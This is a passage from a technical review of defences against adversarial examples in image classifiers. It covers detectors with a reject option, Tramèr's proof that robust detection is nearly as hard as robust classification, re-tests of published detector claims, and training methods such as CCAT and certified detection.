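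Combining detectors also increases false alarms. If three detectors each reject 5% of clean images, together they reject between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The combination gives the most protection when the detectors reject different images, but it also raises the most false alarms then.

### Newer detectors and independent re-tests

Later checks of other defences have often had results similar to those from 2017. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as a cycle in which adaptive attacks break one defence after another. It cites a second review, in which adaptive attacks also broke thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020.

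*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined AmI, a 2018 detector that uses explanations of the network's decisions. It found that AmI missed some adversarial examples and that the original test set had contained no clean images, so that test could not reveal false alarms.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) re-tested defences against patches, which are conspicuous patterns that cover a small part of a scene. Adaptive attacks easily beat one defence, SAC, but hardly affected another, PAD. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, partly because randomness makes an adaptive attack harder to train. This resistance may not last, because dropout also benefited from randomness in 2017 until Carlini and Wagner changed the attack.

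Developers now more often attack their own detectors. *USAD* (2026) describes an attack that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic used by the paper's detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), whose detector looks for inconsistencies between layers, uses smooth approximations in place of steps that would block the attacker's gradient. But not all developers do this. *FeatureLens* (2025), which computes 51 features of each image, lists tests on three standard attacks and a ready-made collection of adversarial images.

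Another sign of an attack is a series of similar images, which an attacker may have to send to the system while searching for one that works. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tracks such series. It reports that an adaptive attack named OARS still succeeded, but only by adding so much noise that the result was no longer a proper adversarial example. This kind of detector can't help against someone who prepares an image on another network and sends it once.

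Vashagh and Razavi-Far proposed two detectors in 2026. One, described in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, uses a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It compares each image with many general descriptions, and a small network trained on the scores recognises unusual patterns in them. They measured the chance that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean image, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10 this was about 98% to 99% for most static attacks. It averaged 79.3% for attacks designed to take the detector into account.

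Even 79.3% may be too high. In the same test, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's hidden values lie from typical ones, scored 69.3% under adaptive attack. In *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), a simpler version of that detector scored only 0.55%, meaning that it almost always rated the altered images as more normal than the clean ones. The models differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the attack in the first test may have been much weaker.

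*Learning to Verify* tested four older types of detector in this way on three datasets, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and thresholds set to reject about 5% of clean images. Between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks on the classifier also got past the detector. The paper's own detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. It learns to give the original labels to images altered to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier has too little confidence in the classifier's answer.

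Adaptive attackers got past the verifier 51% to 57% of the time, so it caught almost half of the attacks that would have beaten the older detectors. But with an L2 budget of 3.0, they succeeded about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN's house numbers. On CIFAR-10, that budget allows a larger total change than 8/255, which allows an L2 change of only 1.74.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. One part used patterns in the classifier's hidden values to make the training examples harder. Without it, attackers on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier less often, 51% of the time instead of 57%. When they removed the training on adversarial examples, attackers got past it 99.8% of the time. Nearly all the protection therefore came from teaching a second network to classify altered images correctly, which is what a robust classifier does.

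## The proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

The verifier's reliance on robust classification fits an earlier result. In 2021, Tramèr proved that anyone with a robust detector can turn it into a classifier that is robust to input changes half as large. This classifier would be far too slow to run, but building it takes no further training.

Tramèr introduces the result with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. Apart from running time, the two claims are equivalent. Researchers would have doubted A, because the best classifier of the time trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. They had less reason to doubt B, because rejecting an altered image seems easier than classifying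 it and there were no established results for robust detectors to compare it with.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose that a detector mislabels or rejects a share α of clean inputs, and that its robust accuracy with rejection is 1 − β at budget ε. Then, by the theorem, one can build a classifier that mislabels at most a share α of clean inputs and has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − β at budget ε/2.

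The classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

If the detector is robust on a clean input x of class y, it answers y on x and either answers y or rejects everywhere within ε of x. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it answers y, because x̂ is within ε of x.

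If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across some other accepted input x′ first. By the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, where y is the only label the detector gives. The classifier therefore answers y whichever accepted input it finds.

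The classifier is thus robust at ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at ε. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's, because it copies the detector's label on every clean input the detector accepts. Rejecting a clean input already counts as an error for the detector, so the search can't do worse on those inputs.

A simple example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the clean inputs are 2, of class A, and 8, of class B. A detector answers A below 3 and B above 7, and rejects everything from 3 to 7. An attacker who can change an input by up to 5 can raise the 2 to at most 7 and lower the 8 to at least 3, and the detector rejects both results. The detector is therefore robust at a budget of 5, so the classifier should be robust at 2.5.

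An attacker with that budget can move an input from 2 to 4.5. The detector rejects 4.5, so the classifier searches from 2 to 7 for an accepted input. All the accepted inputs in that range are below 3 and labelled A, so the classifier correctly answers A. If the attacker could move the input to 4.6, the classifier would search from 2.1 to 7.1, and it might find an accepted input just above 7 and answer B.

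Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message. After two flips, 000 has become 110, which is nearer to 111. In Tramèr's comparison, a clean image is a valid message, an adversarial example is a message with errors, and the classifier's search corresponds to looking for a valid message nearby. One difference is that engineers can design valid messages to be far apart but can't choose how far pictures of cats are from pictures of dogs.

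The theorem also extends some known limits on classifiers to detectors. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a robust error of at least some β at budget ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have a robust error with rejection of at least β at 2ε, because otherwise one could convert it into a classifier that breaks the limit. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Limits on the amount of training data needed for robustness carry over in the same way, but limits on computing time don't. For a task where nobody can efficiently learn a robust classifier, an efficient robust detector may still exist, because the theorem guarantees only a slow classifier.

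### From a classifier to a detector

The converse turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, x̂ is close to a boundary between classes, and the detector rejects it. Otherwise, the detector outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

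Suppose this detector accepts an altered input x̂ within ε of the clean input x and gives it the wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. The point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier mislabels an input within ε/2 of x and is therefore not robust on x at that distance.

Converting a classifier into a detector this way lowers clean accuracy. Suppose that a classifier is right on 95% of clean images but robust at 4/255 on only 79%. The detector made from it is robust at 8/255 on those 79%, but those are also the only clean images it answers correctly. It rejects the other 16% that the classifier labels correctly, because they lie too close to a boundary. A developer who can't accept so many rejections has to search a smaller area and settle for less protection. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) did this on CIFAR-10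 in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, using a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, to keep rejections to about 5% of correctly classified clean images. Their best detector of this kind had a robust accuracy with rejection of 57.1% at 8/255, compared with 50% for the same type of classifier with an ordinary confidence threshold.

Tramèr states the converse for any distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which some distances don't have. For example, if distance is the number of changed pixels and ε is one pixel, the detector searches within half a pixel of x̂. That region contains only x̂, so the detector never rejects. If it is built from a classifier that is right on every clean image but wrong after a single changed pixel, it has the same weakness. The problem doesn't arise for L2 or L∞ when pixel values can vary continuously, and the first theorem doesn't need a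 halfway point.

For some classifiers, a developer can replace the search with a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the label. If the proof succeeds, the detector returns the label; otherwise it rejects the input. This is fast enough to use, but such proofs also fail on some safe inputs, so the detector rejects more inputs than it would with a complete search.

### Why a slow classifier matters

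The search in the first theorem is computationally infeasible. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which range from 0 to 255, can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient-based search is faster but is not guaranteed to find an accepted image.

The theorem is of interest even though human vision already shows that robust classification is possible, because it specifies a classifier that anyone could write down today from a trained detector, using the same training data. If the detector is as good as its designers report, they have also solved a problem on which others have made slow progress, unless unlimited computing time makes that problem much easier.

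Tramèr thinks it probably doesn't, because data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one for an artificial task with two bell-shaped clouds of points, however much computation the developer uses. They also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. All the failures are on new images, so further effort on the training images can improve little.

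This evidence is only suggestive. The proof covers an artificial task, and the CIFAR-10 result shows only how one training method uses computation. There are also artificial tasks for which robustness does depend on computing power. Tramèr doubts that recognising photographs is like these tasks, because people do it robustly and so some efficient process must exist, but he says he knows of no answer to the general question.

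Results on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests robust classifiers with a standard set of attacks, make the distinction between data and computation less clear. A copy of its CIFAR-10 table on Carlini's website includes classifiers trained with 10 million and 100 million synthetic images but doesn't mark them as using extra data. If the image generator had learned only from the original training set, any gain came from computation, not new photographs.

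But that computation takes place during training. The classifier in the theorem starts from a finished detector and can use more computation only to search harder when an input arrives, which is more limited. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, constructed tasks in which extra computation at this stage lets a defence succeed where a fixed model can't. However, they designed these tasks to show this, and the tasks involve generating outputs, which can have many correct answers. No comparable result exists for image classifiers, so a detector that implies a huge advance in classification deserves suspicion, though the implication doesn't refute it.

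### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. For each detector, he compared the robust accuracy with rejection implied by its designers' results at budget ε to the accuracy of the best robust classifier he knew of at ε/2.

Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with rejection, so he usually had to estimate it from other rates:

robust error with rejection ≤ false positives + misses + clean errors

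False positives are clean images that the detector rejects, misses are adversarial examples that it accepts, and clean errors are clean images that the classifier mislabels. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector for CIFAR-10 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 44%. Its robust accuracy with rejection was therefore at least 56%, if the attack was as strong as possible. The claimed accuracy may have been higher, because the sum counts some images twice, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects. He left out papers that gave only a single overall score, because they had no usable rates.

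For example, the results for Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector imply a robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9. If that is right, the theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with at least 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45. The best actual classifier had 30% at 1.45.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than any known one. The exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. He tested two of the detectors on two datasets each, which makes 16 comparisons in total, and the table shows nine of them.

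| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
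| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the best known classifiers. This fits most of them, but the margin was only two percentage points for Yu and colleagues, four for Grosse and colleagues, and seven for Feinman and colleagues. It was at least 11 points for each of the other nine.

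None of the papers said that its method would lead to a breakthrough in classification. The high figures are most likely due to weak attacks. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against static attackers, and Tramèr treated the results as worst-case estimates, which some designers may not have intended. Carlini and Wagner had already beaten methods by Grosse, Feinman, and Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2017, so for these the check confirmed what an attack had shown. The check takes a few minutes of arithmetic, while designing a good adaptive attack can take weeks.

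Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9, where its rates implied at least 74%. This claim was impossible regardless of the state of research on classifiers, because that budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker could usually replace the image with a clean picture of another digit, which any usable detector has to accept. Their attack was adaptive, but it evidently did not include this option.

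The best robust classifiers have improved somewhat since 2021. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of 66.1% for a classifier from 2021 and 71.1% for one from 2023. A detector tested at 16/255 would therefore have to exceed about 71%, not 66%, for its claim to imply a record classifier. The list has only three entries, so the best current figure may be higher. If accuracy had risen by five points at every perturbation budget, Feinman and colleagues' claim would be almost level with the best classifiers, while Miller's and Raghuram's claims would still be at least 40 points above them.

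### Defences with proofs

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given input. A weak attack can't inflate their robustness figures, so these defences are a good way to test whether detectors can withstand about twice the budget that classifiers can.

On CIFAR-10, a detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a proven robust accuracy with rejection of 37% at 8/255. A classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255. When Tramèr doubled both perturbation budgets, the detector had 32% and the classifier 33%. The reject option let the defenders cover twice the distance with almost the same accuracy, as the theorems would suggest.

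He cautions that the theorem means less here, because computing power clearly helps with proofs. Given enough time, one could prove that any robust classifier is robust by checking every image within the budget. The best classifier without a proof had about 79% at 4/255, twice the proven figure, so the comparison may reflect the limits of proof methods as much as those of the models. It also involves only one detector and one classifier. Still, Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector is fast enough to use, and it came within two points of the slow detector that one could build from Zhang and colleagues' classifier using the converse.

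### Checking the specialists

The same arithmetic applies to the 2020 ensemble of specialists. On MNIST, Abbasi and colleagues reported an E_A of 18.58% for fast gradient sign examples with a step of 0.2, and an E_D of 0.73%. They sum to about 19%, so if the attack had been the strongest possible, the robust accuracy with rejection would have been about 81% at an L∞ distance of 0.2. That would imply a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of about 81% at a distance of 0.1.

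Such a classifier would not be surprising. The classifier that Tramèr compared with Grosse and colleagues' detector had 94% robust accuracy at 0.25, and it must do at least as well at a smaller budget. On CIFAR-10, E_A and E_D add up to about 47%, which leaves 53% robust accuracy at 0.03, or nearly 8/255. The implied classifier would have about 53% at half that distance, again well below the best classifier's 79%.

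The specialists therefore pass, but this doesn't show that they are robust. The check can only catch claims that are too good to be true, so a weak defence with modest figures will pass. The specialists' figures also come from static attackers who never saw the ensemble. When the same researchers ran a two-step fast gradient sign attack directly on the MNIST ensemble, it succeeded 45% of the time. That would lower the estimate from 81% to about 54% if the budget was the same. He et al. had beaten the 2017 version on practically every image, although with a different measure of distance.

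### What twice the distance is worth

The factor of two can matter a lot. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier has to give that image a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%, whereas a detector can reject the image. On CIFAR-10, the converse would turn a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 into a detector with 79% at 8/255, where the best classifiers of the time had about 66%. However, the detector would also reject some clean images.

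Speed also matters, because a classifier that needs 10²⁹³¹ checks is no use as a working defence, even if it would do as well as a detector. Researchers could therefore make progress by building detectors that match the slow constructions but run in a usable time, as Sheikholeslami and colleagues nearly did.

Both theorems also assume an attacker who can find any change within the budget. A detector meant only to stop examples made on other networks may do much better than the best robust classifiers without implying any breakthrough, as long as its designers don't claim it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

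The proofs need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so they don't cover adversarial patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the size of the connected area it covers. Suppose an attacker puts a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier's search then changes another 5 × 5 pixels in the bottom right corner. Each change covers 25 pixels, but the smallest square containing both covers all 1,024. A detector that is robust against a patch twice as large therefore might not give the right label for the image the search finds. Tramèr left open whether detecting patches is much easier than classifying images despite them.

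*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) applies his argument outside the study of adversarial examples, to model stealing, in which someone copies a model by collecting its answers to many inputs. The answers are useful only for inputs like those the model was trained on. A thief who has labels and can reliably recognise such inputs could already classify them, so would have less reason to steal the model.

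### When rejecting small changes has a cost

Chen and colleagues object to the measure behind the theorems, though not to the theorems themselves, because it lets a model reject any altered input without penalty. On MNIST, for example, a model called CCAT had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.5% at an L∞ distance of 0.4 and rejected only 1.8% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of 0.02 or less (about five steps out of 255) was enough to make it reject, so an attacker could stop it from reading almost any digit.

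They therefore count a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is the usual robust accuracy with rejection, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust accuracy, because every rejection within the budget is then an error. They prove a more general converse for two classes. If a detector rejects every input within δε of a classifier's boundary, its error is at most the classifier's robust error at the larger of these two distances:

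(α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε

The best choice of δ makes the two equal, which gives a distance of (1 + α)ε/2. At α = 0 this is the familiar ε/2. If the detector must also answer correctly on all changes up to half the budget (α = 1/2), the distance is 3ε/4. At α = 1 it is ε, and detection no longer has an advantage over classification. They also show that the bound is tight, since no detector can do better on some simple tasks.

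For L2 and L∞ distances, the construction that turns a detector into a classifier can be adapted to detectors that answer correctly on everything within αε of a clean input. The search then only has to reach the edge of that zone, so a radius of (1 − α)ε/2 is enough, and the classifier is robust up to (1 + α)ε/2. The larger the disturbances on which a system's users need answers, the closer detection comes to being exactly as hard as classification.

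### When the defender sees the test inputs

Both theorems concern a model that stays fixed after training. A defender who receives many inputs at once can adapt the model to them before answering, even without knowing their labels. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2020 that this combines well with rejection. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes their algorithm, Rejectron, in detail. Rejectron first trains an ordinary classifier, then looks for a second one that agrees with it on every training example but disagrees on as many of the new inputs as possible. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats this until it can't find much more disagreement.

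If two classifiers fit the training data equally well but label a new input differently, the training data don't determine the input's label. The ensemble of specialists relied on a similar idea, but its members were fixed before any attack, while Rejectron looks for disagreement on the inputs it has to judge. Rejectron's guarantee covers any alteration, however large, provided that the algorithm can search the whole family of classifiers. It has done badly with deep networks. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured its robust accuracy under a strong adaptive attack as 72.1% on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10, where the best setting rejected no inputs.

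Palumbo and colleagues returned to changes within a fixed distance and used Tramèr's converse in their own proof. Suppose some classifier in the family is perfectly robust at a distance m. Earlier work showed that a defender who sees the test inputs but can't reject any can learn to withstand changes of up to m/2. Palumbo and colleagues extended this to 3m/2 for a defender who can also reject inputs near a boundary. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to the complexity of the family, whereas under the known guarantees for rejection alone it grows exponentially. However, the result holds only if their procedure finds a suitable model, which it may not.

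Their practical version trains on the test inputs as well as the training images, then rejects inputs near a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it had a robust accuracy of 73.9% under an adaptive attack they designed for it. They ran Tramèr's check themselves and noted that this accuracy is below the 79% that the best classifier reaches at 4/255. Most of the gain came from rejection, since accuracy fell to 51.6% without it but only to 72.5% without training on the test inputs.

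It is less clear how much rejection adds to ordinary adversarial training. Their adversarially trained network scored 44.8% without a reject option. For an adversarially trained network with a reject option, the paper reports 63.4% in one table and 45.8% in another, under what appears to be the same kind of attack.

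## Models trained to classify and reject together

An adversarially trained network already has a usable reject option, because its confidence still gives some indication under attack of whether its answer is right. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They then rejected the images each network was least confident about, using a threshold that discarded at most 5% of the correct answers. The ordinary network was right on about 0.2% of the altered images, with or without the threshold. The adversarially trained network was right on 53.6% of all the altered images and 57.2% of those it accepted.

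That gain is small. If the 5% refers to the altered images, the threshold removed only about 18% of the wrong answers. Pang and colleagues also tried an ideal rejection score, the network's confidence in the true class, which can't be computed in practice because the true class of a new image is unknown. This score raised accuracy on accepted images to 88.8%. Several groups have tried to close part of this gap by training for rejection and robustness together, instead of adding a detector after ordinary training.

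### Confidence that falls as the change grows

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) addresses a weakness of adversarial training, which trains a network to be fully confident in the right class on every altered image up to the budget but does not constrain its confidence on larger changes. The network can therefore remain confident just outside the budget, where attackers often find adversarial examples. The paper's method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as the change grows, in the hope that its confidence stays low on larger and unfamiliar changes.

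Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the change δ within the budget that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. The network then learns to output this distribution over the K classes:

target = λ · (all confidence in the right class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K in every class)

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10

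On CIFAR-10, K is 10 and ε is 0.03. For a change of 0.003, a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the target is about 41% for the right class and 6.5% for each of the others. For a change of 0.015, half the budget, λ is about 0.001, and the target is almost uniform, with 10.1% for the right class and just under 10% for each of the others.

Stutz and colleagues use a small example to show why confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) can also improve accuracy on clean images. Suppose that 70% of inputs are the number 0, of class B, and 30% are the number ε, of class A. An attacker who can change an input by up to ε can turn either into the other, so adversarial training uses both labels at both points. The network learns to predict the more common label, B, at both points and gets 30% of clean inputs wrong. In CCAT, an input moved by the full ε has a target of half A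 and half B. This target favours neither class, so the clean examples determine the prediction and the network classifies both points correctly.

At test time the network rejects any image whose highest confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, and used the same kind of threshold for the networks they compared with CCAT. They ran up to seven attacks for each distance, including one that raises the confidence in a wrong class, and kept the worst result for each image. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers among the CIFAR-10 images that can get past the threshold. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L0 counts them. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

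| Network | Clean images, no threshold | L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | L∞, 0.06 | L2, 2 | L1, 24 | L0, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 16.6 | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 |
| TRADES | 15.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 36.9 |
| CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 |

CCAT made the fewest errors on clean images and under the three unfamiliar distances, but the most on the attack it was trained against. TRADES may have done better there partly because its network was about ten times as large. CCAT was also meant to protect against L∞ changes twice as large as those used in training, but it failed to do so. It did better at this on SVHN, where its error at 0.06 was 53.1%, compared with 87.1% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. On MNIST its error at 0.4 was 11.9%, while the other networks, adversarially trained at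 0.3, had errors of 100%.

These figures depend on how many attack runs are combined. On SVHN, the strongest single run gave CCAT an error of 23.6%, but combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. The adversarially trained network's error rose less, from 52.1% to 56.0%.

CCAT showed the same sensitivity when Pang and colleagues re-tested it on CIFAR-10. Against 100 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, it correctly classified 51.7% of the images it accepted. An attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn lowered this to 34.2%, whereas the accuracy of TRADES with a confidence threshold fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%. CCAT's 34.2% is close to the 31.6% implied by the 68.4% error that Stutz and colleagues had reported themselves.

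At a budget of 16/255, however, Pang and colleagues used only the first attack and reported 45.1% for CCAT, ahead of TRADES. Stutz and colleagues had reported 7.6% for CCAT under stronger attacks at nearly the same budget. The two groups trained different networks and used different thresholds, but a gap this large suggests that the first attack missed most of CCAT's errors.

In Chen and colleagues' re-test on MNIST, CCAT's robust accuracy with rejection at 0.4 was 75.5%. That is an error of 24.5%, about twice the 11.9% that Stutz and colleagues had reported. The newer measure also counts rejected clean images as errors, but these were too few (1.8%) to explain the difference.

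### A second output that estimates the true confidence

Pang and colleagues' own method tries to estimate the ideal score from their first experiment, which is the network's confidence in the true class. This score is useful because confidences add up to 1. When the network's confidence in its answer is above one half and the answer is right, its confidence in the true class is the same number. If the answer is wrong, its confidence in the true class is at most the remainder, which is below one half.

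A small extra network reads the values in the classifier's last hidden layer and outputs a number A between 0 and 1. The system rejects an image when this product is below a threshold:

rectified confidence = confidence in the answer × A

For example, given an altered picture of a cat, a network might give "frog" 60% confidence and "cat" 30%. The ideal A is 0.5, because it lowers the rectified confidence to 0.3, the network's confidence in the true class. If the picture really showed a frog, the ideal A would be 1 and the rectified confidence would stay at 0.6. During training, Pang and colleagues alter each image with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They then minimise the sum of the usual adversarial training loss and a cross-entropy that is lowest when the rectified confidence equals the true confidence.

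They also prove that the two scores together separate right answers from wrong ones under certain conditions. Let c be the confidence in the answer. Suppose A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, where ξ is less than 1, and c is above 1/(2 − ξ). Then:

- if the answer is right, the ideal A is 1, so the rectified confidence is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is above 1/2;
- if the answer is wrong, the true confidence is at most 1 − c, so the rectified confidence is at most 1 − c + cξ/2, which is below 1/2.

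With ξ = 0.5, for example, A may be wrong by up to 0.25 if the confidence is above two thirds. But the proof doesn't limit what an attacker can do to A. The attacker can look for an image on which the label and A are both wrong. Ruling this out for every allowed change would require a robust detector, which is nearly as hard to build as a robust classifier. Pang and colleagues say that about half of the adversarial examples in one of their tests met the theorem's conditions.

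The gains were small. Against 100 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, the second output raised accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images from 57.3% to 58.2% for standard adversarial training and from 57.6% to 58.5% for TRADES. Against ten steps, accuracy with the second output was 58.4%, compared with 57.2% for plain confidence and 88.8% for the ideal score. One variant, which appears to keep the new training but reject by plain confidence, scored 58.5%. If so, the small improvement came from the extra training loss, not the second output.

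Pang and colleagues also attacked the label and the rejection score together, using five different objectives and 500 steps each, and report that their networks outperformed the alternatives. In another adaptive test, the smallest changes they found that fooled the classifier had an average L2 size of 0.87, compared with 3.28 for changes that also evaded rejection. However, they required each adversarial example to have a higher rectified confidence than half of the training images. A system that used this threshold would reject about half of its normal inputs, so an attacker facing a practical threshold should need a smaller change.

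One of their results looks far better than the rest. Under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks behind RobustBench, the network correctly classified 48.6% of all images but 84.3% of those it accepted. AutoAttack is designed to fool classifiers that have no reject option, and when it fails, it returns the clean image. The threshold therefore had to separate successful attacks from clean images, which is easier than separating them from altered images that the network still classifies correctly.

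### Charging more for rejecting a small change

None of these results penalize a model for rejecting an altered image, however slight the alteration. This favors CCAT, because an attacker can make it reject almost any MNIST digit with a change of 0.02 or less. This weakness follows from CCAT's training target, which, with a budget of 0.3, gives the right class only 55% confidence for a change of 0.02.

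Chen and colleagues replace the free rejection with a rejection loss ℓ(r), which depends on the size r of the change and never rises as r grows. They use two kinds:

- the step loss is 1 for changes up to a chosen share of the budget and 0 for larger ones;
- the ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the edge of the budget.

With t = 1, rejecting an image that was changed by a fifth of the budget has a loss of 0.8. A wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ℓ(r), and the attacker picks the allowed change with the highest loss. The total robust loss is the average of these highest losses over all images.

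Since developers often don't know which rejection loss a user will want, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. Let s(α) be the error when rejections count as errors for changes up to αε, as in their theorem. For a loss that falls from 1 to 0 over the budget, the curve gives the total:

total robust loss = −∫ s(α) dℓ(αε), for α from 0 to 1

This is because an image that the model never mislabels but starts to reject at a distance r counts as an error for every α above r/ε, and the loss function falls by ℓ(r) over that range. For the ramp with t = 1, the total is the average height of the curve.

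CCAT does very badly by this measure. Its error on MNIST at a budget of 0.4 is 24.5% at α = 0, but at least 99.3% once α reaches 0.05, so its total loss under the ramp is at least 95%. A classifier that never rejects has the same error at every α, so its total loss equals its ordinary robust error. If that error were 50%, its total loss would be about half of CCAT's, although its error by the old measure would be about twice CCAT's.

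Chen and colleagues' own detector, CPR, leaves adversarial training as it is and rejects an image when a search finds a nearby image that the model labels differently. They report that CPR lowered the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% for different rejection losses, whether or not the attacks were used in training.

CPR's search radius sets the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the radius was about 17.5% of the budget. For two classes, Chen and colleagues' theorem then bounds the detector's error by the classifier's error at 82.5% of the budget, or 6.6/255, as long as users need answers only for changes up to 65% of the budget. If users need answers for changes above 82.5% of the budget, the theorem no longer guarantees that rejecting is better than always answering. Chen and colleagues also saw this trade-off in their experiments.

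### Detectors with a guarantee

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, train a network with an extra class for rejection and prove which images it protects. They chose proofs because adaptive attacks had broken most earlier detectors. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) writes their training loss as

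L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural

L_natural is the loss on clean images. L_robust is the worst loss within the budget when only the right class counts as correct, and L_abstain is the same loss when either the right class or the extra class counts as correct. The method bounds how far each value inside the network can move as every pixel varies within the budget. If these bounds show that the right class or the extra class always scores above every wrong class, no attack within the budget can get a wrong label accepted for that image.

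Tramèr compared the detector's proven 37% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with 33% for a classifier without rejection.

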